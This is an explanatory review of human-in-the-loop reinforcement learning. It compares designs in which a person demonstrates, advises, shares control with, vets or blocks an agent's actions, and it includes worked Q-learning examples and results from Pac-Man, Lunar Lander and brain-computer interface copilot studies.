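# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: designs in which a person acts first, vets, overrides or corrects rewards, and how they compare

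## The reinforcement-learning loop and the points where a person can enter it

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person takes part while an artificial agent learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error: the agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores well. The engineer sets up the task but otherwise stays out of it. The person in the loop might be a safety driver in a car that is learning to steer, or an operator who must approve each movement of a robot arm before the motors turn.

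Some researchers use the term much more broadly. Taylor argues in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that all reinforcement learning has a human in the loop, because people define the rewards, pick the problem and decide whether to deploy the result. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) take the same view in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey Taylor co-wrote, and divide the human's role into development, learning, evaluation and deployment phases. They are right that people decide a great deal before training starts, but a term that covers every reinforcement learner cannot help anyone choose between designs. The narrower sense covers the learning phase and any overriding after deployment, when a person can intervene between one step of the agent and the next, and the exact point of intervention matters a good deal.

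### States, actions, rewards and values

At each step, the agent observes a *state*, s, which describes the situation, and chooses an *action*, a. The environment then returns a *reward*, r, which is a single number, and a new state, s′. Together, (s, a, r, s′) make up one transition, and a basic reinforcement learner learns only from these transitions. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

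The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the shorter route. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

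The *action value* Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. An agent that knew the true values would have an easy life, since it could take the highest-valued action in every state. In practice it starts with guesses and corrects them. The best-known rule for doing so is Q-learning, which changes one estimate after each transition:

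Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate, calculated as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value the agent had predicted. The step size η sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update.

*Reinforcement Learning* works the rule through on a column of three cells, where stepping off the bottom earns a reward of 1. All estimates start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The first episode ends when the agent steps down from the third cell, and the value of that move becomes 0 + 1 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 1. In the second episode the agent moves down from the second cell to the third. The reward is zero, but the best action in the third cell now has a value of 1, so the update gives 0 + 1 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] = 0.9.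 An episode later the first cell's downward move reaches 0.81. (With η = 0.5 the second cell's correction, from the same starting values, would have been 0.45.)

Information about the reward thus spreads backwards, in this example by one cell per episode. Until the agent first reaches a reward, it has no such information and moves more or less at random. It also learns that a move is disastrous by making it. These two problems are the main reasons for putting a person in the loop.

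Q-learning is an *off-policy* method. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes off-policy learning as backing up values for the best policy, independent of the agent's behaviour, and on-policy learning as backing up values for the policy that currently selects that behaviour. SARSA, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even when that is a random action taken to explore. In a standard test, the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff and the agent moves at random about one time in ten. Q-learning learns the path along the edge, which would be best if the agent never moved at random, and the agent sometimes falls off. SARSA learns a longer path away from the edge.

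The distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods matters once a person chooses some of the actions. An off-policy method can use transitions from any source, including old logs from a system that never learned anything, so a person's steps are as useful as the agent's own. An on-policy method trained on the same steps learns the value of the agent and person acting together, which may overstate how well the agent would do alone. However, *Reinforcement Learning* explains that combining off-policy learning with neural networks and with estimates built on other estimates can make the values grow without bound, and that the remedies are partly heuristic. The proof that tabular Q-learning finds the true values also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A person who deliberately keeps the agent away from certain actions breaks that condition, but this usually does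 little harm because nobody wants the agent to take those actions.

### Three channels and a program between them

All the traffic between agent and environment runs over three channels, and a person can interfere with any of them.

| Channel | Direction | What a person can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Agent to environment | Supply the action, replace it or hold it back |
| State | Environment to agent | Simplify the state, hide parts of it or substitute a simulated one |
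| Reward | Environment to agent | Add to the reward, change it or supply it outright |

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) turned this picture into a general framework in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They place a *protocol program* between the agent and the environment to handle everything that passes between the two. The agent is a function L that takes a state and a reward and returns an action. The protocol program has the same inputs and output, so it can replace the agent without any change to the environment. It may consult the agent L, the person H, or both, in any order, and it may alter what it passes between them. The person needs no knowledge of the learning algorithm. There are seven families of protocol, one for each combination of the three channels (state, reward and action) that a protocol can alter.

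The simplest program is plain reinforcement learning, with the agent in control. It passes the state and reward to L and returns the action L chooses. The human-in-control program returns H(s,r) instead, so the person sees the state and reward and picks the action. As written, this program never calls L, so the agent receives no states or rewards and learns nothing. For the agent to learn from the person's actions, a design must add at least a record of those actions and their results.

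In the reward-manipulation program, a person replaces the environment's reward before it reaches the agent. The program passes the state and reward to the person, takes back a new reward, and calls L with that reward and the original state. It then sends the agent's action to the environment unchanged. The agent is not told that the reward came from a person. A related and now very common design replaces the live person with a model of people's judgements. Retzlaff and colleagues describe how ChatGPT's training first fitted a reward model to human feedback and then optimised the policy against it.

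Two further programs are action pruning and training in simulation. Action pruning withholds the actions that a person rejects. Training in simulation connects the agent to a simulator instead of the real environment until the person watching declares it ready.

Abel and colleagues concede that, because the framework is so general, neither side can adapt to the other. The agent cannot ask a question when it is unsure, and the person cannot pick the most useful advice without knowing what the agent already knows or how it explores. They argue that a method tailored to one learning algorithm needs fresh engineering for the next, and researchers change algorithms often. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and that the person is trying in good faith to help. In their experiments, a program stood in for the person because real people make training very slow. The framework is therefore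 a good guide to where a person can enter the loop, but it provides no evidence about how people behave when they do.

Some useful designs need access to the learner's internals. In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drones to defend a restricted area against attacking drones. Their system keeps two stores of past transitions, one for steps a person chose and one for steps the AI chose, and draws each training batch from both in a ratio the designer sets. A protocol program cannot do this because it does not control which stored transitions the agent learns from.

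### Who goes first, and whether the world waits

There are several ways to sort the designs. Arabneydi and colleagues sort by what the person provides: a reward, an action or a demonstration. Retzlaff and colleagues have a similar list for the learning phase, with evaluative feedback, advice on actions, preferences between actions, and demonstrations. Sorting by the form of the input is natural for someone writing the training code, but it lumps together situations that feel nothing alike to the person in them. Arabneydi and colleagues write the choice between human and AI as a switch:

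executed action = φ × (human action) + (1 − φ) × (AI action), where φ is 0 or 1

The formula is correct for a pilot who flies the drone from the start, a supervisor who has just rejected the AI's plan, and a supervisor who takes the controls mid-flight. It leaves out whether the person saw the AI's choice before making their own, and whether anything was moving while they decided.

Yau, Saleem and colleagues (2024), in *The Augmented Intelligence Perspective on Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, instead sort designs by the order in which the person and the AI contribute. They propose three concept designs and try them out in a preliminary Atari study: human intelligence then AI, AI then human intelligence, and the two in parallel. Human-then-AI corresponds to *acting first*, where the person supplies an action or command before the agent chooses. The clearest parallel arrangement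 is *reward correction*, where the agent keeps acting while a person adds to, changes or supplies its rewards.

The AI-then-human class needs dividing because it covers two jobs that have little in common. In *vetting*, the environment pauses until a person, or a learned stand-in for the person, has approved, blocked or replaced each proposed action. In *takeover*, the agent acts freely while a person watches and takes control for some steps, and the environment keeps running while the person decides.

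How long a person has to intervene depends on the task. A program that asks before deleting a file can wait hours for the answer, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in every second that its supervisor spends deciding. Abel and colleagues discuss this difference when they consider how to prevent catastrophes outside simple grids. They point out that a person supervising a very slow car need only stop the one bad action, because the car can avoid an obstacle by braking at the last second. If the car has a lot of momentum, it cannot stop in time, and the person has to recognise the danger well before the collision.

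So the vetter judges an action, while the supervisor of a moving car has to predict its trajectory, often before the agent has done anything plainly wrong. Both can misjudge, but the supervisor can also judge perfectly and still intervene too late. Designers cannot always choose vetting for safety, because it requires an environment that allows a pause. An aircraft in flight keeps moving while someone deliberates, so sending no command is also a decision about how to fly it. Some systems can pause briefly, such as a slow robot arm that can hold its position for a few seconds without harm. Vetting is practical for these if the person answers before the delay changes the situation.

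### Four questions to ask of any design

According to Arabneydi and colleagues, the field has yet to settle what, where, when and how much feedback a person should give. That question is too broad to answer in general, but answering four narrower ones is enough to specify a particular design: who proposes the action, who makes the final decision on it, what the learner records, and when the system calls on the person.

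The proposed action is the one the agent chose, and the executed action is the one that reached the environment after any human change. An *override* occurs when a person, or a stand-in for one, replaces the proposed action with another, through either vetting or takeover. Whoever proposes actions strongly influences which states the agent sees. A person who always acts first will keep the agent in sensible states, and so may never show it the awkward situations it will get into alone. Under reward correction, the agent both proposes the action and decides what is executed, so the person can change its later behavior but cannot prevent anything on the current step.

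When a person overrides the agent, it is easy to overlook which action the learner records, because the difference isn't visible from outside the system. Suppose the agent proposes to turn left, the person turns right instead, and all goes well. If the learner stores "right" as the action, the transition matches what happened, but if it stores "left", it attributes the good result to a move the agent never made. It may also matter to store who chose the action, and Arabneydi and colleagues keep two separate stores for this purpose.

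The *gate* is the rule that decides when the system calls the person, and the *intervention rate* is the share of steps on which the person is in control. A gate can be as simple as a random draw. In the drone system, the agent explores with probability ε, and when it explores, the person supplies the action with probability φ, so the person acts on a fraction φ × ε of all steps. With ε = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, that is one step in ten. The designers reduce ε during training, which gradually phases the person out, and they also let the person influence φ. A gate that responds to danger is harder to build because it needs a way to detect the danger.

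### The lava gridworld

A small example from Abel and colleagues can distinguish the designs. An agent moves one square at a time over a grid, where the goal square gives a reward of +1, lava squares give −200, and the rest give nothing. Without discounting, one fall into lava cancels the reward from 200 successful trips. Each square is named by its column and then its row, counting from the bottom. Moving down from square 34 leads to 33, which is safe, and moving right from 33 leads to 43, which is lava.

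Suppose the agent knows nothing, stands on square 33 and tries to go right. If it falls, the Q-learning update with η = 0.5 changes the value of that move from 0 to 0.5 × (−200) = −100. In Abel and colleagues' protocol, the person sees the attempt and sends no action to the environment. The agent receives square 33 again as its next state, with a reward of −200 or lower. If the reward is exactly −200, the update again gives −100, so the agent has learned to avoid the move as well as if it had fallen. It has also learned something slightly false, namely that moving right from 33 leads back to 33, because it cannot distinguish the person's interference from the way the environment works.

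In vetting, the agent proposes to step right from square 33 into the lava, and the person refuses before it moves. If the person acts first, they choose a safe move from 33, or name the next safe square to head for, before the agent has chosen anything. Takeover needs a clock, with the agent's moves going through at every tick. The person watches the agent come down from 34 towards the lava, takes control, steers for a few squares and lets go. If they are one tick late, the agent is already in the lava. Under reward correction, the person might subtract a point whenever the agent moves from 34 to 33, to discourage it from approaching that corner, but the penalty doesn't block any moves, so the agent still falls in if it steps right from 33.

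## The person acts first and the agent follows or refines

Showing an agent what to do is the simplest way to reduce its trial and error. A person can do this before training by recording demonstrations, or during training by naming an action when the agent reaches a difficult state. In shared control, the person keeps issuing commands for as long as the system runs, and the agent adjusts them. The person acts first in all three designs, but how much control they have varies considerably.

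### Demonstrations recorded before training

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard format as a series of pairs, each holding a state and the action the person took in it. The most direct use of the recording is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the agent to predict the person's action from the state. Cloning uses no rewards, so the agent learns to copy the person's mistakes too.

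A reinforcement learner can do more with the recording if it also contains the rewards and the states that followed. Many off-policy learners keep a *replay memory*, a store of past transitions that they sample in random batches for updates. The designer loads the demonstrations into this store, and the agent trains on them before it takes its first step. The agent then acts and adds its own transitions, so later batches mix the person's steps with its own. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, support keeping the person's steps in the store throughout training because repeating an expert's actions, however often, does not guarantee that the agent's policy has fully absorbed them.

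The three-cell column from the Q-learning example illustrates the gain. On its own, the agent needed three episodes to learn a value of 0.81 for moving down from the first cell. If a person instead records one trip down the column, the agent can replay the three steps in reverse order, again with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The last step then gets a value of 1, the middle one 0.9 and the first 0.81, all before the agent has moved.

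The recording usually contains no failures. A competent person crossing the lava grid never steps into lava, so no recorded transition includes the −200 penalty. The agent learns a safe route, but its estimate for stepping into lava stays at the starting value until it tries that move. An agent that only copies the person also moves further from the recorded states with each small error. Systems such as DAgger and HIL-SERL address this by having a person correct the agent in the states it reaches by itself.

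Demonstrations can also be hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues point out that imitation may need a large amount of high-quality data, and that people do some tasks too badly to be worth copying, though they may still be able to judge whether the agent did well. Sometimes nobody can record useful data in advance, for instance because the details of the task are still unknown. Advice during training avoids this problem because the person responds only to situations that come up.

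### Advice on a budget

In *action advice*, the agent reaches a state and the person names an action for it. The agent follows the advice with probability p and otherwise chooses its own action, and the designer lowers p during training. If p starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 1% per episode, the agent follows about a third of the advice after 100 episodes and about 4% after 300. The drone system of Arabneydi and colleagues phases the person out in a similar way.

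Much of the research uses a cruder schedule, in which the agent follows every piece of advice until a fixed budget runs out, so p drops from 1 to 0 at once. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how a teacher should spend such a budget, using programs as both teacher and student. The teacher has already mastered the task and can see the student's states and actions, but not its internal workings. The student needs almost no modification because its learning rule already handles exploratory actions and can treat advice as lucky exploration. If its starting values are too high, however, the student keeps turning to untried actions and is slow to repeat the advised ones, so Torrey and Taylor started them low.

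They compared four rules for spending the budget:

| Rule | When the teacher advises | Does it need to see the student's intended action? |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | In every state until the budget runs out | No |
| Importance advising | When the state's importance reaches a threshold | No |
| Mistake correcting | When the state is important and the student intends a wrong action | Yes, the student announces it |
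| Predictive advising | When the state is important and the teacher expects a wrong action | No, the teacher predicts it |

The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values, according to the teacher:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

In the lava grid without discounting, every move from a square with no lava beside it is worth 1, because the agent can still reach the goal afterwards. Such a square therefore has an importance of 0. On square 33, the safe moves are also worth 1, but stepping right is worth −200 if a fall ends the episode, so the importance is 201. A teacher using this rule saves its advice for squares like 33.

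In mistake correcting, the student proposes an action before the teacher intervenes, which reverses the usual order of advice and makes it a form of vetting. Torrey and Taylor include it mainly as an upper bound on what the other rules could achieve. Predictive advising approximates mistake correcting without requiring the student to announce its action. After each episode, the teacher trains a classifier on the states the student met and the actions it took, then uses the classifier to predict what the student will do next.

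In the main tests, students played Pac-Man and could receive advice on up to 1,000 steps, about half the length of one well-played game. Without advice, students that described the maze with 16 simple features could reach about 2,600 points, and those that used seven carefully engineered features could reach about 3,800. Random play scored 250. Students received no advice while their performance was being measured, so the scores reflect only what they had learned.

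When teacher and student used the same features, all four rules significantly sped up learning for the 16-feature students. All but early advising did so for the 7-feature students. Mistake correcting and predictive advising both did better than importance advising for both groups, even though predictive advising's predictions were right only 79% of the time for 16-feature students and 86% for 7-feature students. When a 7-feature teacher advised a 16-feature student, prediction accuracy fell to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the advice budget was 100 steps and the gains were smaller. Predictions among the three possible actions were right only about half the time, and predictive advising no longer beat importance advising.

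The comparison with early advising slightly favors importance advising, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best, while early advising has no threshold to tune. Importance advising was only slightly better, so some of its lead could come from this tuning. The case for correcting mistakes is stronger, because it was compared with importance advising, which was also tuned over ten thresholds.

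These rules are also harder for a person to follow than for a program. People have no table of action values for calculating a state's importance, and they have to keep watching to notice important states. The best mistake-correcting teacher for the 7-feature students spread its 1,000 pieces of advice over 100 episodes of up to 2,000 steps each, so a human in its place might have to watch as many as 200,000 steps. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* extends the framework with human teachers in mind. It counts the teacher's attention as well as the advice, and lets teacher and student share the job of starting an exchange.

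### Advice from someone who is unsure

People advising an agent often have only a hunch, and if they wait until they are certain, their advice may come too late to help. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) presents a method that accepts uncertain advice. Dagenais and David tested it on a version of Frozen Lake, a 12 × 12 grid with holes covering a fifth of the map. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole, which ends the episode.

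The adviser rates some squares from −2 to +2 before the agent starts exploring. The method turns each rating into three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the square is good, disbelief, and uncertainty. It then combines these numbers with the agent's initial policy, changing the probability of each move that leads into the rated square.

Suppose each of the four moves starts with a probability of 25% and the adviser gives one neighbouring square the lowest rating. With an uncertainty of 0.5, the formulas lower the probability of stepping there to about 16%. With an uncertainty of 0.8 it falls only to about 22%, and with no uncertainty it falls to zero. Setting the uncertainty to zero is risky because an agent that never tries the move can't find out that the adviser was wrong.

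Dagenais and David ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, so a perfect agent would have collected a total reward of 10,000. Without advice, the agent averaged 698. A human adviser who rated 10% of the squares (about 14 of them) or 5% (about seven) produced these averages:

| Uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
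| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

At uncertainties of 0.6 and above, the advised agent did not perform statistically significantly differently from the unadvised one. But at the top of the table, rating just 14 squares a single time raised the agent's score from 7% of the possible reward to 98%.

The human adviser was one of the researchers and could see the whole map, and the researchers set the uncertainty by hand. The table therefore shows what happens when a learner discounts well-informed advice. The experiment doesn't cover advisers who are really unsure, who will also sometimes be wrong.

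### Weak teachers and teachers who leave

An agent that only copies its teacher can't outperform it, but one that also learns from rewards can. In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, some 16-feature teachers advised 7-feature students, which had more potential than their teachers. Under mistake correcting and predictive advising, these students learned faster than they would have alone and eventually outperformed their teachers. None of the teachers did any harm. The advice budget probably helped, because it forced the weaker teacher to stop advising. Torrey and Taylor warn that too much advice could hold back a student that differs a lot from its teacher.

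The ceiling can return if the agent treats the person's suggestion as the thing to maximise. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe "myopic" agents that pick whichever action earns the most immediate reward according to the person's suggestion, and report that such agents tend to overfit. They also note that guided exploration assumes the person knows at least one near-optimal way to do the task. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) extends the mathematics of advice, which usually assumes an optimal teacher, to imperfect ones. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found in Pac-Man that choosing between imperfect teachers depends on the spread of each teacher's scores relative to their average, as well as on the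 average itself.

A different problem arises when advice stops, because the agent may have done well with it without learning much. Suppose an advised move ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the step size η is 0.1. One success raises the agent's estimate for that move from 0 to 0.1. If the estimate for some mediocre alternative is already 0.2, the agent goes back to the alternative as soon as the teacher stops advising. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, similarly note that in noisy environments, performing an advised action once may not be enough to master it. Their student agents can reuse old advice instead of asking again, and significantly outperformed students that could not.

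İlhan (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a student agent that builds a model of its teacher from past advice. Once the advice budget runs out, the student consults the model in situations that seem familiar and acts on its own in others. This keeps the advice available, but if the teacher was weak, the student will keep getting weak advice for as long as it relies on the model.

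Ilhan and colleagues consider the opposite timing problem, in which the teacher arrives late. By then, a student that asks for advice when a state is new to it or its value estimates are uncertain has settled into poor habits on its own, and nothing looks new or uncertain enough to prompt a question. Ilhan and colleagues therefore measure novelty only against the states in which the student has already received advice. In a small grid and five simplified Atari games, this matched the best existing methods, and it had a clear advantage when the teacher was absent early on.

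### Shared control

In shared control, the person keeps acting throughout because the agent needs information that only the person has. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses the game Lunar Lander, in which a pilot steers a spacecraft down to a landing site. Only the human pilot can see the flags that mark the site, so the agent, called the copilot, has to work out the destination from the pilot's commands.

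At each step the pilot presses a key, and the copilot receives that command along with its own readings of position, speed and tilt. It uses both to estimate the value of every action, discards only the poor ones, and executes whichever remaining action is most similar to the command. It does this instead of always executing the highest-valued action because people steer by watching what their commands do, and a pilot whose commands have no visible effect soon gives worse ones.

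"Poor" has an exact meaning. The copilot first subtracts the lowest action value from all of them, which gives shifted values Q′, and then keeps every action for which

Q′(s,a) ≥ (1 − α) × Q′(s, best action)

The tolerance α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 8 and 2. Subtracting the lowest value, 2, gives 8, 6 and 0. With α = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the first two actions remain. If the pilot commanded the second action, the copilot executes it, even though the first is slightly better. If the pilot commanded the third, the copilot replaces it with whichever of the first two is nearer to the command. In Lunar Lander, the nearer action is the one that matches the command on more of the two settings, steering and main engine.

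The subtraction matters when values are negative. Without it, values of −2, −4 and −10 would give a threshold of 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4, and no action would qualify. After the subtraction, the values are again 8, 6 and 0.

The pilot acts first and the copilot makes the final choice, with α setting the copilot's tolerance for actions worse than the best one. At α = 0, the copilot allows only the best action and uses the pilot's command only as evidence of what the pilot wants. At α = 1, it allows every action and does exactly what the pilot commands.

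Because a copilot needs a lot of practice and pilots have limited patience, Reddy and colleagues first trained it without a person. The reward penalised speed and tilt, and included a large bonus for landing or a large penalty for crashing. They then fine-tuned the copilot on data from the human pilot. They ran the learning updates only between episodes, because updating after every step could make the controls lag.

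In simulation, an otherwise optimal pilot that was slow to change its actions landed successfully in 15% of episodes and crashed in 75%. With a copilot, it landed successfully in 29% and crashed in 19%. The copilot alone crashed slightly less often, in 16% of episodes, but landed at the right site in under 3% because it had no information about where to land.

Twelve people then played an easier version, 30 episodes with a copilot and 30 without. All twelve landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. The human-copilot pairs landed more often than the copilot alone, but they also crashed more often because the copilot tolerated human commands. Participants found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and felt that it steadied the craft too much, which slowed the descent. *AvE* (2020) directly rewards the copilot for keeping the craft easy for its user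 to steer.

Four people also flew a real quadrotor, and the copilot helped again, although Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal. In that test, they set α to 1 while the person was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise, so the copilot could not override the person and flew only when they let go of the keys.

A copilot can also become too specialised to the pilot it trained with. One simulated pilot used only the side thrusters, to signal which way to go, and left the rest to the copilot. It landed 46% of the time with a copilot trained alongside it, but never with one trained with the slow pilot.

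### Copilots for brain-computer interfaces

Shared control is most useful when the person's commands are very noisy. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) used electrical signals recorded through a cap on the scalp. This method avoids the risks of brain surgery, but the signals are much harder to read than those from implants. The study had four main participants, three without impairments and one with paralysed legs. A decoder recognised four attempted actions, such as moving the left leg, and turned them into cursor movements.

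Lee and colleagues trained the cursor copilot with reinforcement learning in simulation, using artificial decoder output instead of real brain signals. At every step, the copilot observes the cursor's path, estimates how likely each target is to be the intended one, and pulls the cursor towards the more likely ones. The person has to reach one of eight small targets and stay on it for half a second. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a later review, gives the published result that the copilot raised the hit rate 2.1-fold for the unimpaired participants and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant. The preprint's figures were 2.26 and 4.33. Most of the gain came at the end of the movement. Lee and colleagues found no significant change in the time to touch a target, but the median time needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds.

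A second copilot helped participants move coloured blocks with a robotic arm. This one follows a fixed rule and learned nothing by reinforcement. A camera locates the blocks and their destinations, and when the person steers the arm within 2.54 centimetres of one, the copilot does the grasping or placing. The supplement to the published study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives the number of successful single-block trials:

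| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant (S2) | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired (H1) | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired (H2) | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired (H4) | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer task, participants had to move four blocks in a set order and could correct their errors. The paralysed participant left 93% of the blocks in the right place. UCLA Samueli's announcement, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), reports that this participant took about six and a half minutes.

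These effects are large, but they come from very few people. The researchers also tested two other people with paralysed legs for a day each, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. A copilot can give little help when the person's intended movements are so hard to decode. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with a single patient and tasks that do not resemble daily life.

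Fernández also writes that the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. But Lee and colleagues warn that sharing control may reduce the user's autonomy, causing frustration and worse performance. Research on similar systems gives some support to both views. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial, describes a system in which giving the robots more autonomy reduced the user's workload without a loss of accuracy. However, *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users wanted more control, even though highly autonomous systems can do the task better than direct control by brain signals.

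The arm copilot occasionally made mistakes. In one early trial with the paralysed participant, it picked up the wrong block. The participant could put the block back and try again, but turning the copilot off was hardly an option, because the participant had completed none of the 32 trials without it.

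## The person vets each action before it is executed

The agent proposes an action, and the environment waits while a person approves, blocks or replaces it. If the person objects, the agent usually also receives a penalty, which makes it less likely to propose the same action again. The reviewer needs less skill than a demonstrator or an adviser, because recognising a terrible action is easier than finding the best one. However, the reviewer must respond at every step, even though they approve most actions.

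### A blocked step into the lava

The pruning program of Abel and colleagues, which blocked the step into lava from square 33, holds a list of forbidden state-action pairs. As long as the agent's proposal is on the list, the program calls the agent again with the same square and the penalty, and the agent makes another proposal. The first block lowered the agent's estimate for moving right to −100. If the agent proposes the same move again, the estimate falls to −150, and the agent is still on square 33. The environment receives only one action, however many proposals the agent makes.

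The program stores each move the person blocks, so the person has to judge it only once. In a small grid, the person can stop vetting once the agent has tried every catastrophic move. For environments with too many states to list, such as video games, Abel and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the person's decisions and letting it take over once it passes a test on unseen examples.

### How good the reviewer has to be

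People don't know exact action values, so it matters how a reviewer's errors affect which actions get blocked. Suppose the reviewer's estimate Q_H(s,a) is within β of the true value Q\*(s,a) for every action, and the reviewer blocks an action when its estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. Abel and colleagues prove that such a reviewer never blocks an optimal action and never allows an action whose true value is more than 4β below the best.

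For the first part, let a\* be an optimal action and b the action with the highest estimate. Then

Q_H(s,a\*) ≥ Q\*(s,a\*) − β ≥ Q\*(s,b) − β ≥ Q_H(s,b) − 2β

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no action has a higher true value than a\*. The estimate for a\* is therefore within 2β of the highest estimate, so the reviewer allows a\*.

For the second part, take any action a that the reviewer admits. Its estimate is at most 2β below that of b, so

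Q\*(s,a) ≥ Q_H(s,a) − β ≥ Q_H(s,b) − 3β ≥ Q_H(s,a\*) − 3β ≥ Q\*(s,a\*) − 4β

The rule tolerates large errors in the reviewer's estimates when the danger is large. On square 33, the gap between the safe moves and the lava is 201. A reviewer whose estimates are off by as much as 50 will still block the lava, since 4 × 50 is less than 201, and will not block any of the safe moves, since they are all optimal. Blocking inefficient moves requires much more accurate estimates. If one route is worth 0.86 and a slightly longer one 0.84, β has to be below 0.005 before the rule is certain to block the longer route. Vetting is therefore suited to stopping disasters, and the agent has to learn finer distinctions from its rewards.

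Abel and colleagues also state their result as an inequality about the agent's whole policy. It says that, at every point in training, the value of following the agent's policy is at most 4β below the value of acting optimally. This does not follow from the proof. Q\*(s,a) is the value of taking one questionable action and *acting well afterwards*, whereas an agent may take a questionable action at every step. It can then lose up to 4β now, γ × 4β at the next step and so on, which adds up to

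4β + γ4β + γ²4β + … = 4β / (1 − γ)

An example with one state and two actions reaches this limit. The actions have rewards of 1 and −1, and γ = 0.9. Always choosing the good action gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the true action values are 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for the good action and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 for the bad one. With β = 0.5, the reviewer may estimate them at 9.5 and 8.5. The cut-off is then 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so both actions remain allowed. An agent that always picks the bad action gets a return of −10, which is 20 worse than optimal, while the paper's inequality allows a loss of only 2.

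Vetting is meant to protect against an agent that hasn't learned yet, even if a reasonable learner would soon notice that one action is rewarded and the other penalized. For an agent that hasn't learned, the correct guarantee is weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

### Tests with a program as the reviewer

Abel and colleagues tested pruning in two simple domains. The first was Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, to which they added a speed limit for the paddle and a large negative reward for breaking it. One agent had a reviewer that blocked any action that would break the limit, and the other had to learn from the penalty. After 400,000 actions, the unreviewed agent had almost caught up in average performance, but its total return over that period was around five times worse. The odd transitions that blocking creates did not appear to harm the reviewed agent's learning.

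In the second domain, Taxi, the agent drives around a 10 × 10 grid, collects a passenger and delivers them. The reviewer blocked any attempt to drop the passenger in the wrong place, with a penalty of just 0.01. The aim was to speed up learning, rather than to protect anyone, by removing the many situations in which the passenger has been left in the wrong place. Q-learning collected substantially more reward with pruning. R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and plans with it, effectively solved the task within a few episodes.

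In Catcher, the program that stood in for the person checked whether each action would exceed the speed limit, so its judgements were always right and took no noticeable time. Abel and colleagues point out that a person could easily make the same judgement by reading the paddle's speed, but judging 400,000 actions at one second each would take 111 hours.

### Training a Blocker to replace the person

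In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame of an Atari game, slowed to a manageable speed, for the first 4.5 hours of an agent's training. Two of the researchers filled this role. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, and the agent received a penalty in place of the game's reward.

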